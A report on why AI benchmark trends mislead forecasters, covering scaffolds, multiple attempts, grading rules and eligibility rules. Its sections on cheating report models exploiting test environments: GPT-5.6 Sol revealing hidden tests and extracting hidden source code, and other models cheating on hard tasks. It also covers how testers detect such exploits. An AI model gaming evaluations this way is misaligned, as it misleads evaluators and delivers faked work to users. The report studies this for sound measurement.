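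| Shortfall | 5 points | 5 points | 13 points |
| Observed score | 35% | 43% | 51% |

In the steady case, the observed gain jumps from 12 points to 20 because somebody found a better scaffold for the last model. In the accelerating case, the true gain doubles from 8 points to 16, but the observed gain stays at 8 points a year because the last model was poorly tested.

For time horizons, the shortfall is easier to treat as a factor. Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months, and a tester elicits half the possible horizon from one model and all of it from another released a year later. The true horizon has doubled twice in that year, but the observed horizon has doubled three times, so the measured doubling time is four months.

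Real scores can be just as misleading. Anthropic released this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and each has a lower and a higher score on SWE-bench Verified. The apparent gain over those four months depends on which scores the forecaster picks:

| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (simple scaffold) | 62.3% (no custom scaffold) | 29 points |
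| 62.2% (best public scaffold) | 70.3% (custom scaffold) | 8 points |
| 33% (simple scaffold) | 70.3% (custom scaffold) | 37 points |
| 62.2% (best public scaffold) | 62.3% (no custom scaffold) | 0 points |

The last two rows mix levels of elicitation, so they deserve no weight. Even the first row is a poor match, because different teams built the two simple setups and Anthropic's may well have suited its own model better. The 8-point gain is probably closer to the truth, but it also compares scaffolds from different teams.

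### One attempt or the best of several

The number of attempts is part of elicitation, and it causes more confusion than any other part. Whereas a pass@1 score counts one attempt per task, a best-of-k score gives the model k attempts and counts the best one. When the benchmark's own tests pick the winner, testers call the result pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

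1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. The gain on a whole benchmark is smaller, because extra attempts add nothing on tasks that the model always or never solves. Suppose it always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 20%, and has a 50% chance per attempt on each of the rest. Its score is 70% at pass@1 and about 79% with the best of five attempts.

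How a scaffold chooses its final answer matters as much as how many attempts it makes. A scaffold may write five patches, run its own tests and submit the patch that looks best. An engineer could use such a system at work, but not one that chooses the patch using the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, because nobody has such tests when repairing a new bug. In the example above, a scaffold that picked at random among its five patches would still score 70%, and one that could always recognise a working patch would score 79%.

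The leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified accepts only pass@1 submissions, though a system can still generate several patches before submitting one. Developers follow no common rule in their own announcements. If a forecaster uses pass@1 scores for older models and best-of-k scores for newer ones, the resulting trend will partly reflect the increase in the number of attempts.

### Self-reported and independent scores

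Since developers choose their own setups, forecasters may suspect that self-reported scores are too high. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, with one leading model from each of eight developers:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
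| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

(Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed.)

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the comparison could have missed a modest bias. Epoch AI's standard errors are 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's score would have had to be about 4 to 6 points higher than Epoch AI's to stand out. Most of that error probably comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and this affects both scores in the same way. Six of the seven genuinely self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points, which would hardly change a trend even if it reflected a real bias.

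The result probably doesn't carry over to agents, because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, which leaves a tester little to adjust. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's score for GPT-5.4 nano was 15 points higher than the one CAIS got with the Terminus-2 scaffold, but only 0.3 points higher than the result with OpenAI's own tool, Codex. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported an honest score from a favourable setup, but for a trend, the setup matters more than the tester's honesty.

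Developers can also report a score from a model that customers never get. Meta denied 2025 reports that it had done this with Llama 4. According to Forlini, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest positive difference in Epoch AI's table, but that difference, 2.8 points, is no larger than the standard error.

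### Who enters the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Entries on public leaderboards vary widely in how well the models were elicited. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) traced the 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard up to 18 September 2025 to their submitters. Companies submitted 74, including 33 from companies with fewer than 50 employees. Academic teams submitted 42, and 39 of those came from three institutions. The median score was 53.7% for company entries and 36.4% for academic entries.

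This difference is weak evidence of who builds better scaffolds. Academic teams were the first to submit, when models were weaker, and some submitted a range of models to compare them. In August 2025, for example, a batch of low scores appeared on the leaderboard. Most came from the developers of mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal scaffold, who had run it with different models. A trend in the average score would have dipped that month for reasons unrelated to progress.

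Most entries, 94 of the 133, used a single model. Anthropic's Claude models were behind many of the best results, and the top score of 76.8% came from the software company EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet. The spread among entries with the same model gives a rough idea of how much elicitation varied:

| Model used alone | Entries | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 51.6% | 62.8% |
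| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 71.0% | 76.8% |

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest score rose by 14 points and the median by 19.4. The median rose 5.4 points more because the gap between the highest score and the median shrank from 11.2 points to 5.8, as the slope formula implies. The gap may have shrunk because typical teams caught up with the best ones, or because the newer model needed less help. The highest score is also only a rough substitute for the best possible score, and a model with 15 entries has more chances at a lucky result than a model with 10.

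Some entries cannot go into a trend of models. Martinez and Franch found no information about the model behind 18 entries, and other entries combine several models. One entry that scored 76.4% used Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together, so a forecaster cannot attribute the result to any one of them. For 51 entries, the scaffold's code is not public, so outsiders cannot run the next model in the same scaffold to see how much of the gain is due to the model.

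### A forecast with two levels of elicitation

Pimpale and colleagues dealt with this problem in February 2025 by making separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. They began by comparing six methods of forecasting, built from two inputs and three routes. The input was either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. One route fitted a logistic curve directly from the input to the benchmark score. The other two went through a general measure of ability, in two steps:

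z = c·x + d

y = σ(e·z + f)

Here x is the input, z is the model's ability and y is its score. For z they used either the model's Chatbot Arena rating (Elo) or PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. They fitted the straight line only to frontier models but the logistic curve to all models, because they expected weak and strong models to follow the same curve.

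To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and sorted them by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for frontier models:

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
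|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Predicting from release date through PC-1 had the lowest error in the backtest. The forecast used Elo instead because almost every frontier model had a public Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. This added 1.3 points of error, which was a sensible trade. The backtest is limited evidence, though, because some test periods lasted only two months and the forecast looked almost a year ahead. None of the six benchmarks requires an agent with tools, so the backtest couldn't show how uneven elicitation affects the method.

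For the low-elicitation forecast, they ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified with one simple agent. It had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and it stopped after 50 messages or two million tokens (the pieces of text that models process). The scores ranged from 0% for two small Qwen models to 34.2% for o1. For the high-elicitation forecast, they added the results on public leaderboards to their own. They applied the same approach to Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. For RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, METR supplied the scores and had put little work into elicitation, so they made only one forecast:

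| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast |

Only the high-elicitation forecasts should be compared with the actual best scores. At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest. The best score on Cybench was 82%, so the forecast of 66% was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new models that reason at length before answering, but of these two forecasts, only the one for Cybench was too low.

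The 54% forecast should be compared with the score of the best model of January 2026 in the same simple agent, with the same limits, but no such result seems to exist. The substitute closest in design is mini-SWE-Agent, which gives every model the same minimal tools. The forecast may have been too low, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 62.3% without a custom scaffold in the month the forecast came out. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's setup was not the simple agent. Comparing 54% with the record of 80.9% would be worse, because most of the 27-point difference could come from elicitation.

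The two SWE-bench forecasts also imply different speeds. One rises from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 33% to 54%, a gain of 0.87 in log-odds. The high-elicitation forecast rises from the same model's 62.2% to 87%, a gain of 1.40, or about 60% more. Better scaffolds might explain the extra growth, but so could the mixture of data in the high-elicitation series. That series included scores from the simple agent, and outside teams had probably spent more effort on the newer, stronger models. If so, the scores understate older models' abilities more than newer models', which makes the fitted curve too steep. This would help to explain why the high-elicitation forecast was too high.

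The level of elicitation also affected the forecast dates. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with high elicitation (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and in January 2028 with the simple agent. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% by June 2026, well inside the high-elicitation interval, although memorised answers may have raised its score.

### How eligibility rules decide whether a forecast was right

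A forecast of "the best score" needs rules about which scores count. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey set out such rules in unusual detail. AI Digest, a group that publishes explainers about AI, collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, reproduces the conditions for that benchmark:

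- Scaffolds, tools and other elicitation techniques are allowed if they give the AI system no systematic unfair advantage over people.
- The computing time for a task may not cost more than the wages of a person who does it equally well.
- The hidden tests may not choose the best of several attempts.
- If contamination has raised a score substantially, the organisers will adjust or disqualify it.

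Under the rule on attempts, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not count OpenAI's prominent 71.7% score for the preview of o3, because it was the best of five attempts. The preview differed from the model OpenAI later released. *AI 2025 Forecasts* put the record at 62% in December 2024 and 70% by May 2025.

On RE-Bench, the same survey accepted a score of 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each problem, as picked by automatic scoring. Binksmith and colleagues allowed it because the run cost about $1,300, less than people would have charged for the same result. The median human expert reached 0.66 in eight hours, for about $1,500. METR had also reported human results as the best of eight attempts, so those results benefited from choosing among attempts too.

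A cost limit makes the forecast depend on computing prices as well as capability. As computing gets cheaper, a method that was too expensive one year becomes eligible the next, so the record can rise without a new model. The limit can also make the starting score uncertain. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what o3's run on FrontierMath had cost, so the survey listed its score as 24%, a guess based on estimated costs, instead of the 25.2% OpenAI had announced.

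The respondents did well overall. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3's announcement | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
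| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI lists 71.7% as the starting score for SWE-bench Verified after o3's announcement, although AI Digest had ruled that score ineligible. Some respondents said they started their forecasts from about 72%, and others from 55%. The median forecast was 26 points above the best eligible score of 62%, but only 16 points above 71.7%. The actual rise from 62% was 19 points. Forecasters may therefore have overshot partly because they treated a best-of-five score as a pass@1 score that later models only had to improve on.

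Even one strong forecaster made this error. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff member Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 in the survey, but SWE-bench Verified was his worst question relative to other forecasters because he expected too much progress.

Epoch AI was puzzled that the score didn't end closer to 90%, since 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. But that figure is a kind of best-of-k score, because each task gets as many chances as there are models and counts as solved if any of them passes the hidden tests. A single system with one attempt should score lower. A rule that accepted best-of-k scores might well have brought the outcome close to the median forecast of 88%. By mid-2025, OpenAI's coding model codex-1 had already scored 83.9% with eight attempts.

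The starting score for Cybench had a different fault, which was that the organisers did not know of a higher result. The survey materials gave 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for o1. The forecasters' starting point was therefore ten points too low, which may be one reason they underestimated the outcome. The outcomes also depended on which results were available. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thought that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. For OSWorld, Epoch AI first listed 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

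AI 2027, the scenario for which Lifland and Jurkovic made their timelines forecast, shows what happens without such rules. One of its footnotes predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but gave no conditions on attempts or cost. When mid-2025 came, readers disagreed about which results to compare with it:

| Setup | Best scores around mid-2025 | Distance from 85% |
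|---|---|---|
| Eight attempts (codex-1) | 83.9% | 1 point |
| Several attempts (Claude Sonnet 4) | 80.2% | 5 points |
| Leaderboard entry, pass@1 | about 75% | 10 points |

The footnote was about coding agents, which can try a repair, look at the result and try again. This was one argument for accepting several attempts, but it only justifies repeated work within one submission. An agent at work would have no access to the hidden tests, so the argument doesn't justify using them to choose among finished submissions. Lifland co-wrote both AI 2027 and the survey, so the survey's pass@1 rule is a reasonable guide to what the prediction meant. By that rule, the prediction missed by about 10 points, and the record did not pass 85% until 2026.

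The choice of setup matters even more for estimates of the speed of progress. AI 2027 predicted a rise of 15 points from the spring 2025 record of 70%. A score of 75% represents a third of that rise, while codex-1's 83.9% represents more than 90% of it. The second comparison is unfair because the 70% record used one attempt and codex-1's score used eight. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario team's own review, estimated that progress across all the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. That estimate also covers revenue and computing power, so it does not settle how the coding prediction should be graded.

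### Choosing an elicitation policy

The cleanest way to compare models is to run them all with one fixed, simple scaffold, as CAIS does on SWE-bench Pro. Anyone with the scaffold can then add the next model. But the same scaffold can hold some models back more than others. Terminus-2, for example, held GPT-5 back much more than GPT-5.4, which exaggerated the gain between them. A scaffold can also understate a gain. A limit of 50 messages makes no difference to a model that stops after 20, but it may cut off a better model in the middle of a long repair.

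A tester can check whether a simple scaffold distorts the slope of the trend by running one old model and one new model in a much stronger scaffold. If both gain about the same amount in log-odds, the slope from the simple scaffold is sound. If the newer model gains much less, that slope is too steep.

The best available result is the natural choice for forecasting what AI systems can do for their users or what dangers they pose, but the effort behind it varies. Many more teams compete on SWE-bench Verified than on Cybench, which Pimpale and colleagues gave as the likely reason for the small gap between their two Cybench forecasts. People have also had less time to find good scaffolds for new models. In December 2024, the SWE-bench Verified record rose from 55% to 62% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about two months after Anthropic released that version. A forecaster fitting a trend in November would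 have placed its last point too low. Forecasters can give every model the same time by counting only results from the first three months after its release, although this does not equalise the effort.

Reporting both the simple-scaffold scores and the best scores as a range is the most informative policy, provided that the two series stay separate. The forecaster fits a trend to each and reports both slopes. Joining the lowest early score to the highest late one gives an extreme slope that neither series supports, as with the 37-point gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That slope is relevant only if there is evidence that elicitation improved that much between the two tests. The main difficulty is that few models have scores at both levels.

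With so few pairs, a forecaster can take the slope from the fixed scaffold and add the current shortfall to get the level. For example, Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecast of 54% has log-odds of 0.16. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap of 1.21 gives 1.37, or a score of 80%, close to the actual record of 80.9%. One success found in hindsight is weak evidence for this method, and if the 54% was too low, two errors may have cancelled out. But the method at least makes explicit the assumption that scaffolds will help future models as much as they help current ones.

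## When it is unclear what counts as solved

However well a tester runs a model, a person or a program still has to decide which tasks it solved. Four problems can make that count misleading:

- The grader rejects right answers.
- The grader accepts poor answers.
- The model cheats, getting credit without doing the intended work. Researchers also call this reward hacking.
- Testers calculate their percentages on different sets of tasks.

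A short formula shows what the first two do to a trend. Let c be the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the share of its right answers that the grader rejects, and a the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. The measured score is

s = (1 − r)·c + a·(1 − c)

If a grader rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, and both shares are the same for every model, the measured slope is (1 − r − a) times the true slope. With r at 5% and a at 20%, a model that solves 30% of the tasks scores 42.5%, and one that solves 70% scores 72.5%. Both scores are too high, but the gain between them shrinks from 40 points to 30. If a grows over time because more of the newer models' wrong answers pass, the measured slope can be too steep.

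| Problem | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rejects right answers | too low | too flat if the error rate is constant |
| Grader accepts poor answers | too high | too flat if the error rate is constant, possibly too steep if it grows |
| Cheating earns credit | too high | too steep if cheating becomes more common |
| Different task sets | too high or too low | little if all scores use one set, either direction if the set changes partway |

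An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found roughly this pattern when varying the human completion times behind METR's results. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved them up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could change more if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

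### Patches that pass the tests but not a review

Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, would reject many of the patches that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified. For its March 2026 review, METR recruited four active maintainers from 3 of the benchmark's 12 repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main analysis, the maintainers saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected.

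As a control, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing who had written them. They accepted 68%, so some of their rejections reflect differences of taste. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. METR's figures with and without the adjustment imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23% of all patches, or 33% after adjustment. Maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

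METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could probably solve many of the problems with style and project standards. Some of the 24 points therefore come from limited elicitation, and a forecaster who subtracts all 24 would underestimate what a team could get from these models.

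Valid patches seemed to fail the tests only rarely. In a small check of failed patches, METR found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found many more tests that were too narrow, but it examined tasks that a strong model often failed, where such tests should be most common.

The evidence about the trend is much weaker. This table shows how much more slowly the merge rate rose than the test score, in percentage points a year:

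| Analysis | Difference in slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that led at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main result, 9.6 points a year, is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. On scikit-learn, the merge rate actually rose faster than the test score. The third row matters most for extrapolating the frontier, but its 95% interval, roughly −20 to 28 points a year, is too wide to support a conclusion.

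Converting the results into time horizons gives a similar picture:

| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Every model sets a record when graded by the tests, but only three do when graded by the maintainers' decisions, so the grading rule also changes which models enter a running maximum. METR considers the difference in level between the two grading rules robust but draws no conclusion about the doubling times.

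Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the stronger claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. It cites internal OpenAI data in which the horizon for 80% success on real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This evidence is more directly relevant to 2026 than METR's review, but it covers only four months at one company and compares real work with a projection.

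METR's newer tasks also suggest that models perform worse when it is unclear what counts as solved. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results from a single date can't show whether the gap is growing.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

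Cheating can change a result far more than a lenient grader does. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release that summer and got three very different time horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
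| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold, a simple loop in which the model reasons and uses tools. METR thinks the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

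To see how a few runs can have such a large effect, suppose that in six runs on a task of about eight hours, a model typically succeeds honestly in two, fails in one and cheats in three. Its success rate is 33% if the cheating runs count as failures, 67% if the tester discards them, and 83% if they count as successes. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the corresponding horizons are about 3.6, 18 and 51 hours.

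Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly. Sol may have taken shortcuts on some tasks it could have solved, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. But any cheating that METR missed counts as success and raises the estimate, so 11.3 hours isn't a strict lower bound. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for forecasts of useful work, since a customer who gets a faked result has not received the work.

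Discarding the runs assumes that Sol would have succeeded in them about as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks. But models tend to cheat when a task is hard. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task when the task was made hard enough. Discarding such runs therefore removes many likely failures, which biases the horizon upwards. Discarding Sol's runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for locating the 50% point. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end.

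Counting cheating as success assumes that a successful exploit demonstrates the ability to do the task. Finding the flaw may take skill, but the human time for the task doesn't measure that skill. If a program takes a person 20 hours to write and its expected answer takes one hour to find, a model that finds the answer has done one hour's work but gets credit for 20. The result of over 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its tasks.

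METR therefore considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to assess one model's risks, but a forecaster cannot use the judgement as evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to make it.

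Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the standard rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Sol therefore sets no record and is excluded from a running maximum. Under either of the other treatments, it would become the latest point on the trend line.

Models differ in how much they cheat, which can distort the slope. METR measured GPT-5.4's horizon at 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success, according to Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. This is a weak source because it is an AI-generated news item. If its figures are right, the horizon doubled about once from GPT-5.4 to Sol under the standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, and more than four times if cheating counts as success.

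### How testers find cheating

All three treatments depend on knowing which runs to apply them to. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several of its reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide the scores. Some cheating may emerge only in a closer review. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours for its May 2026 risk report, it judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. If that share applied evenly, an apparent success rate of 50% would fall to 42%, and the horizon would be about 30% shorter at a slope of 0.6.

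Other testers use different criteria for exploits. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only when the model carries it out and its commands show the purpose. The model's stated reasoning can support a finding but is never required, because some models reveal much more of it than others. Attempts that the model later undoes still count. Eleven borderline cases are listed separately. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) instead uses an AI judge to give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, gets about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work gets at least 0.85. If a model tried an exploit, undid it and then solved the task honestly, OWE-Bench would count the attempt, but the run would probably score well below 0.85 on SWE-Marathon.

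Automated detection of cheating can work well. The detector in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed one because the record it read did not include the relevant script. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%.

Exploits may also get harder to detect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that exploits now tend to take more steps, and more complex ones. If testers catch nine in ten exploits by older models but only half of those by newer ones, the newer models get extra credit for the exploits that testers miss, and the trend becomes too steep even under METR's strict rule.

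Cheating does not always rise with ability, however. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates from the AI security company Gray Swan for models available in late 2026: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates come from 25 test scenarios and are weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat on METR's tasks. But if a developer trains a model to stop cheating, the model's horizon under the strict rule can rise just because it now attempts tasks that its predecessor forfeited. The forecaster would then attribute the whole rise to ability, when part of it came from a change in behaviour.

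### Scores on different sets of tasks

A SWE-bench Verified score may cover 477, 484, 489 or all 500 tasks, depending on the tester. When a tester leaves out 23 tasks and reports a score of s on the other 477, the score on all 500 lies between

0.954·s (the model fails all 23) and 0.954·s + 4.6 points (it solves all 23)

Here are the bounds for a reported score of 75%:

| Tasks used | Tasks left out | Score on all 500 if it fails the rest | Score on all 500 if it solves the rest |
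|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 23 | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| 484 | 16 | 72.6% | 75.8% |
| 489 | 11 | 73.4% | 75.6% |

The width of the range depends only on the number of missing tasks. The lower bound is further from the reported score because a model that solves 75% of the tasks would probably solve most of the missing ones too. Both extremes are unlikely. Epoch AI notes that 11 of the 16 tasks it leaves out already had at least one successful run on a public leaderboard.

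Even so, the bounds matter when two scores are close. If an older model scored 75% on 477 tasks and a newer one scored 80% on all 500, the apparent 5-point gain could be about 4 to 8 points. The same uncertainty hardly changes the slope of a rise from 30% to 80%.

Correcting faulty tasks can have a much larger effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. If every faulty problem had counted as a failure in the old version, a model that could solve 20% of sound problems would have scored 11.6%. A later model that can solve 40% would score 40% on the corrected test, so joining the two results would give a gain of 28 points, although the real gain was 20. The most difficult tier also shrank from 50 problems to 43, so one more solved problem there adds 2.3 points instead of 2.

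Rescoring can change which model holds the record. In March 2026, ARC Prize's paper on ARC-AGI-3 listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 0.37% as the best score. The revised version of April listed Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50%. The difference would be invisible on a graph of raw percentages. In log-odds, the rise to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is 5.8 from the revised score and 6.1 from the original, a difference of about 5%.

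Testers also change tasks to prevent cheating. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to exploits. Models could find reference solutions on the web or in the git history, which records later changes to the code. The team removed the history and ran all its tests on the repaired versions. Epoch AI also removes later history on SWE-bench Verified and blocks network access. These repairs make new scores more trustworthy, but the new scores may look low next to older ones from versions that leaked answers.

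### RE-Bench without two of its tasks

Forecasters sometimes drop whole tasks to avoid deciding which runs to count. For the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic extrapolated scores on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, using only five of them. They dropped Scaling Law Experiment because a model could succeed by luck, which made it unsuitable for best-of-k scoring. They dropped Restricted MLM Architecture because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not found a prompt that prevented this.

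They then fitted a logistic curve to the record scores. RE-Bench has no known maximum score, so they drew the ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they expected the best human to average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score at the time, about 0.6, and the fitted curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

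By the end of 2025 the record had reached 1.13. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 2.0 that passes through 0.6 in February 2025 and 1.13 in November reaches 1.5 around June 2026, which fits their forecast. This check is rough because it uses only two points, and although both scores come from five of the seven tasks, they may not be the same five.

Dropping a task for every model is cleaner than discarding only the runs in which one model cheated, because all the scores still cover the same tasks. But the forecast then applies to a narrower benchmark. If models were improving more slowly on the two missing tasks, the trend for the remaining five would overstate progress on all seven. Repeatedly removing the tasks that new models exploit could also leave mainly tasks that are easy to grade, where training probably works best.

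### Choosing a remedy

Regrading all models by one rule is the best remedy when the records of their runs survive. *SWE-Marathon* did this for all 1,300 of its runs, and METR's maintainers applied one standard to patches from five models. Regrading only the newest model would distort the slope more, making progress look slower if the new rule is stricter. However, regrading every model requires reviewers to read old runs, and leaderboards often keep only the final score. The slope is also reliable only if the rule catches errors equally well in old and new models.

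If regrading is impossible, the forecaster can use the bounds in the fit. This is easy for missing SWE-bench tasks because the bounds are narrow and certain. For cheating, the forecaster should fit the whole series twice, counting cheating as failure for every model in the first fit and as success for every model in the second. Mixing the two rules would show a rise from 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4, with cheating as failure, to 270 hours for Sol, with cheating as success. That is more than five and a half doublings, which neither rule supports. METR's tasks cannot measure a horizon of 270 hours, so the second fit should treat Sol's horizon only as above 16 hours.

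Splicing is useful when a benchmark has changed version. The forecaster uses models with scores on both versions to work out how the old scores relate to the new ones, then converts the scores of models tested on only one version. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed other tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their grading had errors, or models could easily exploit them.

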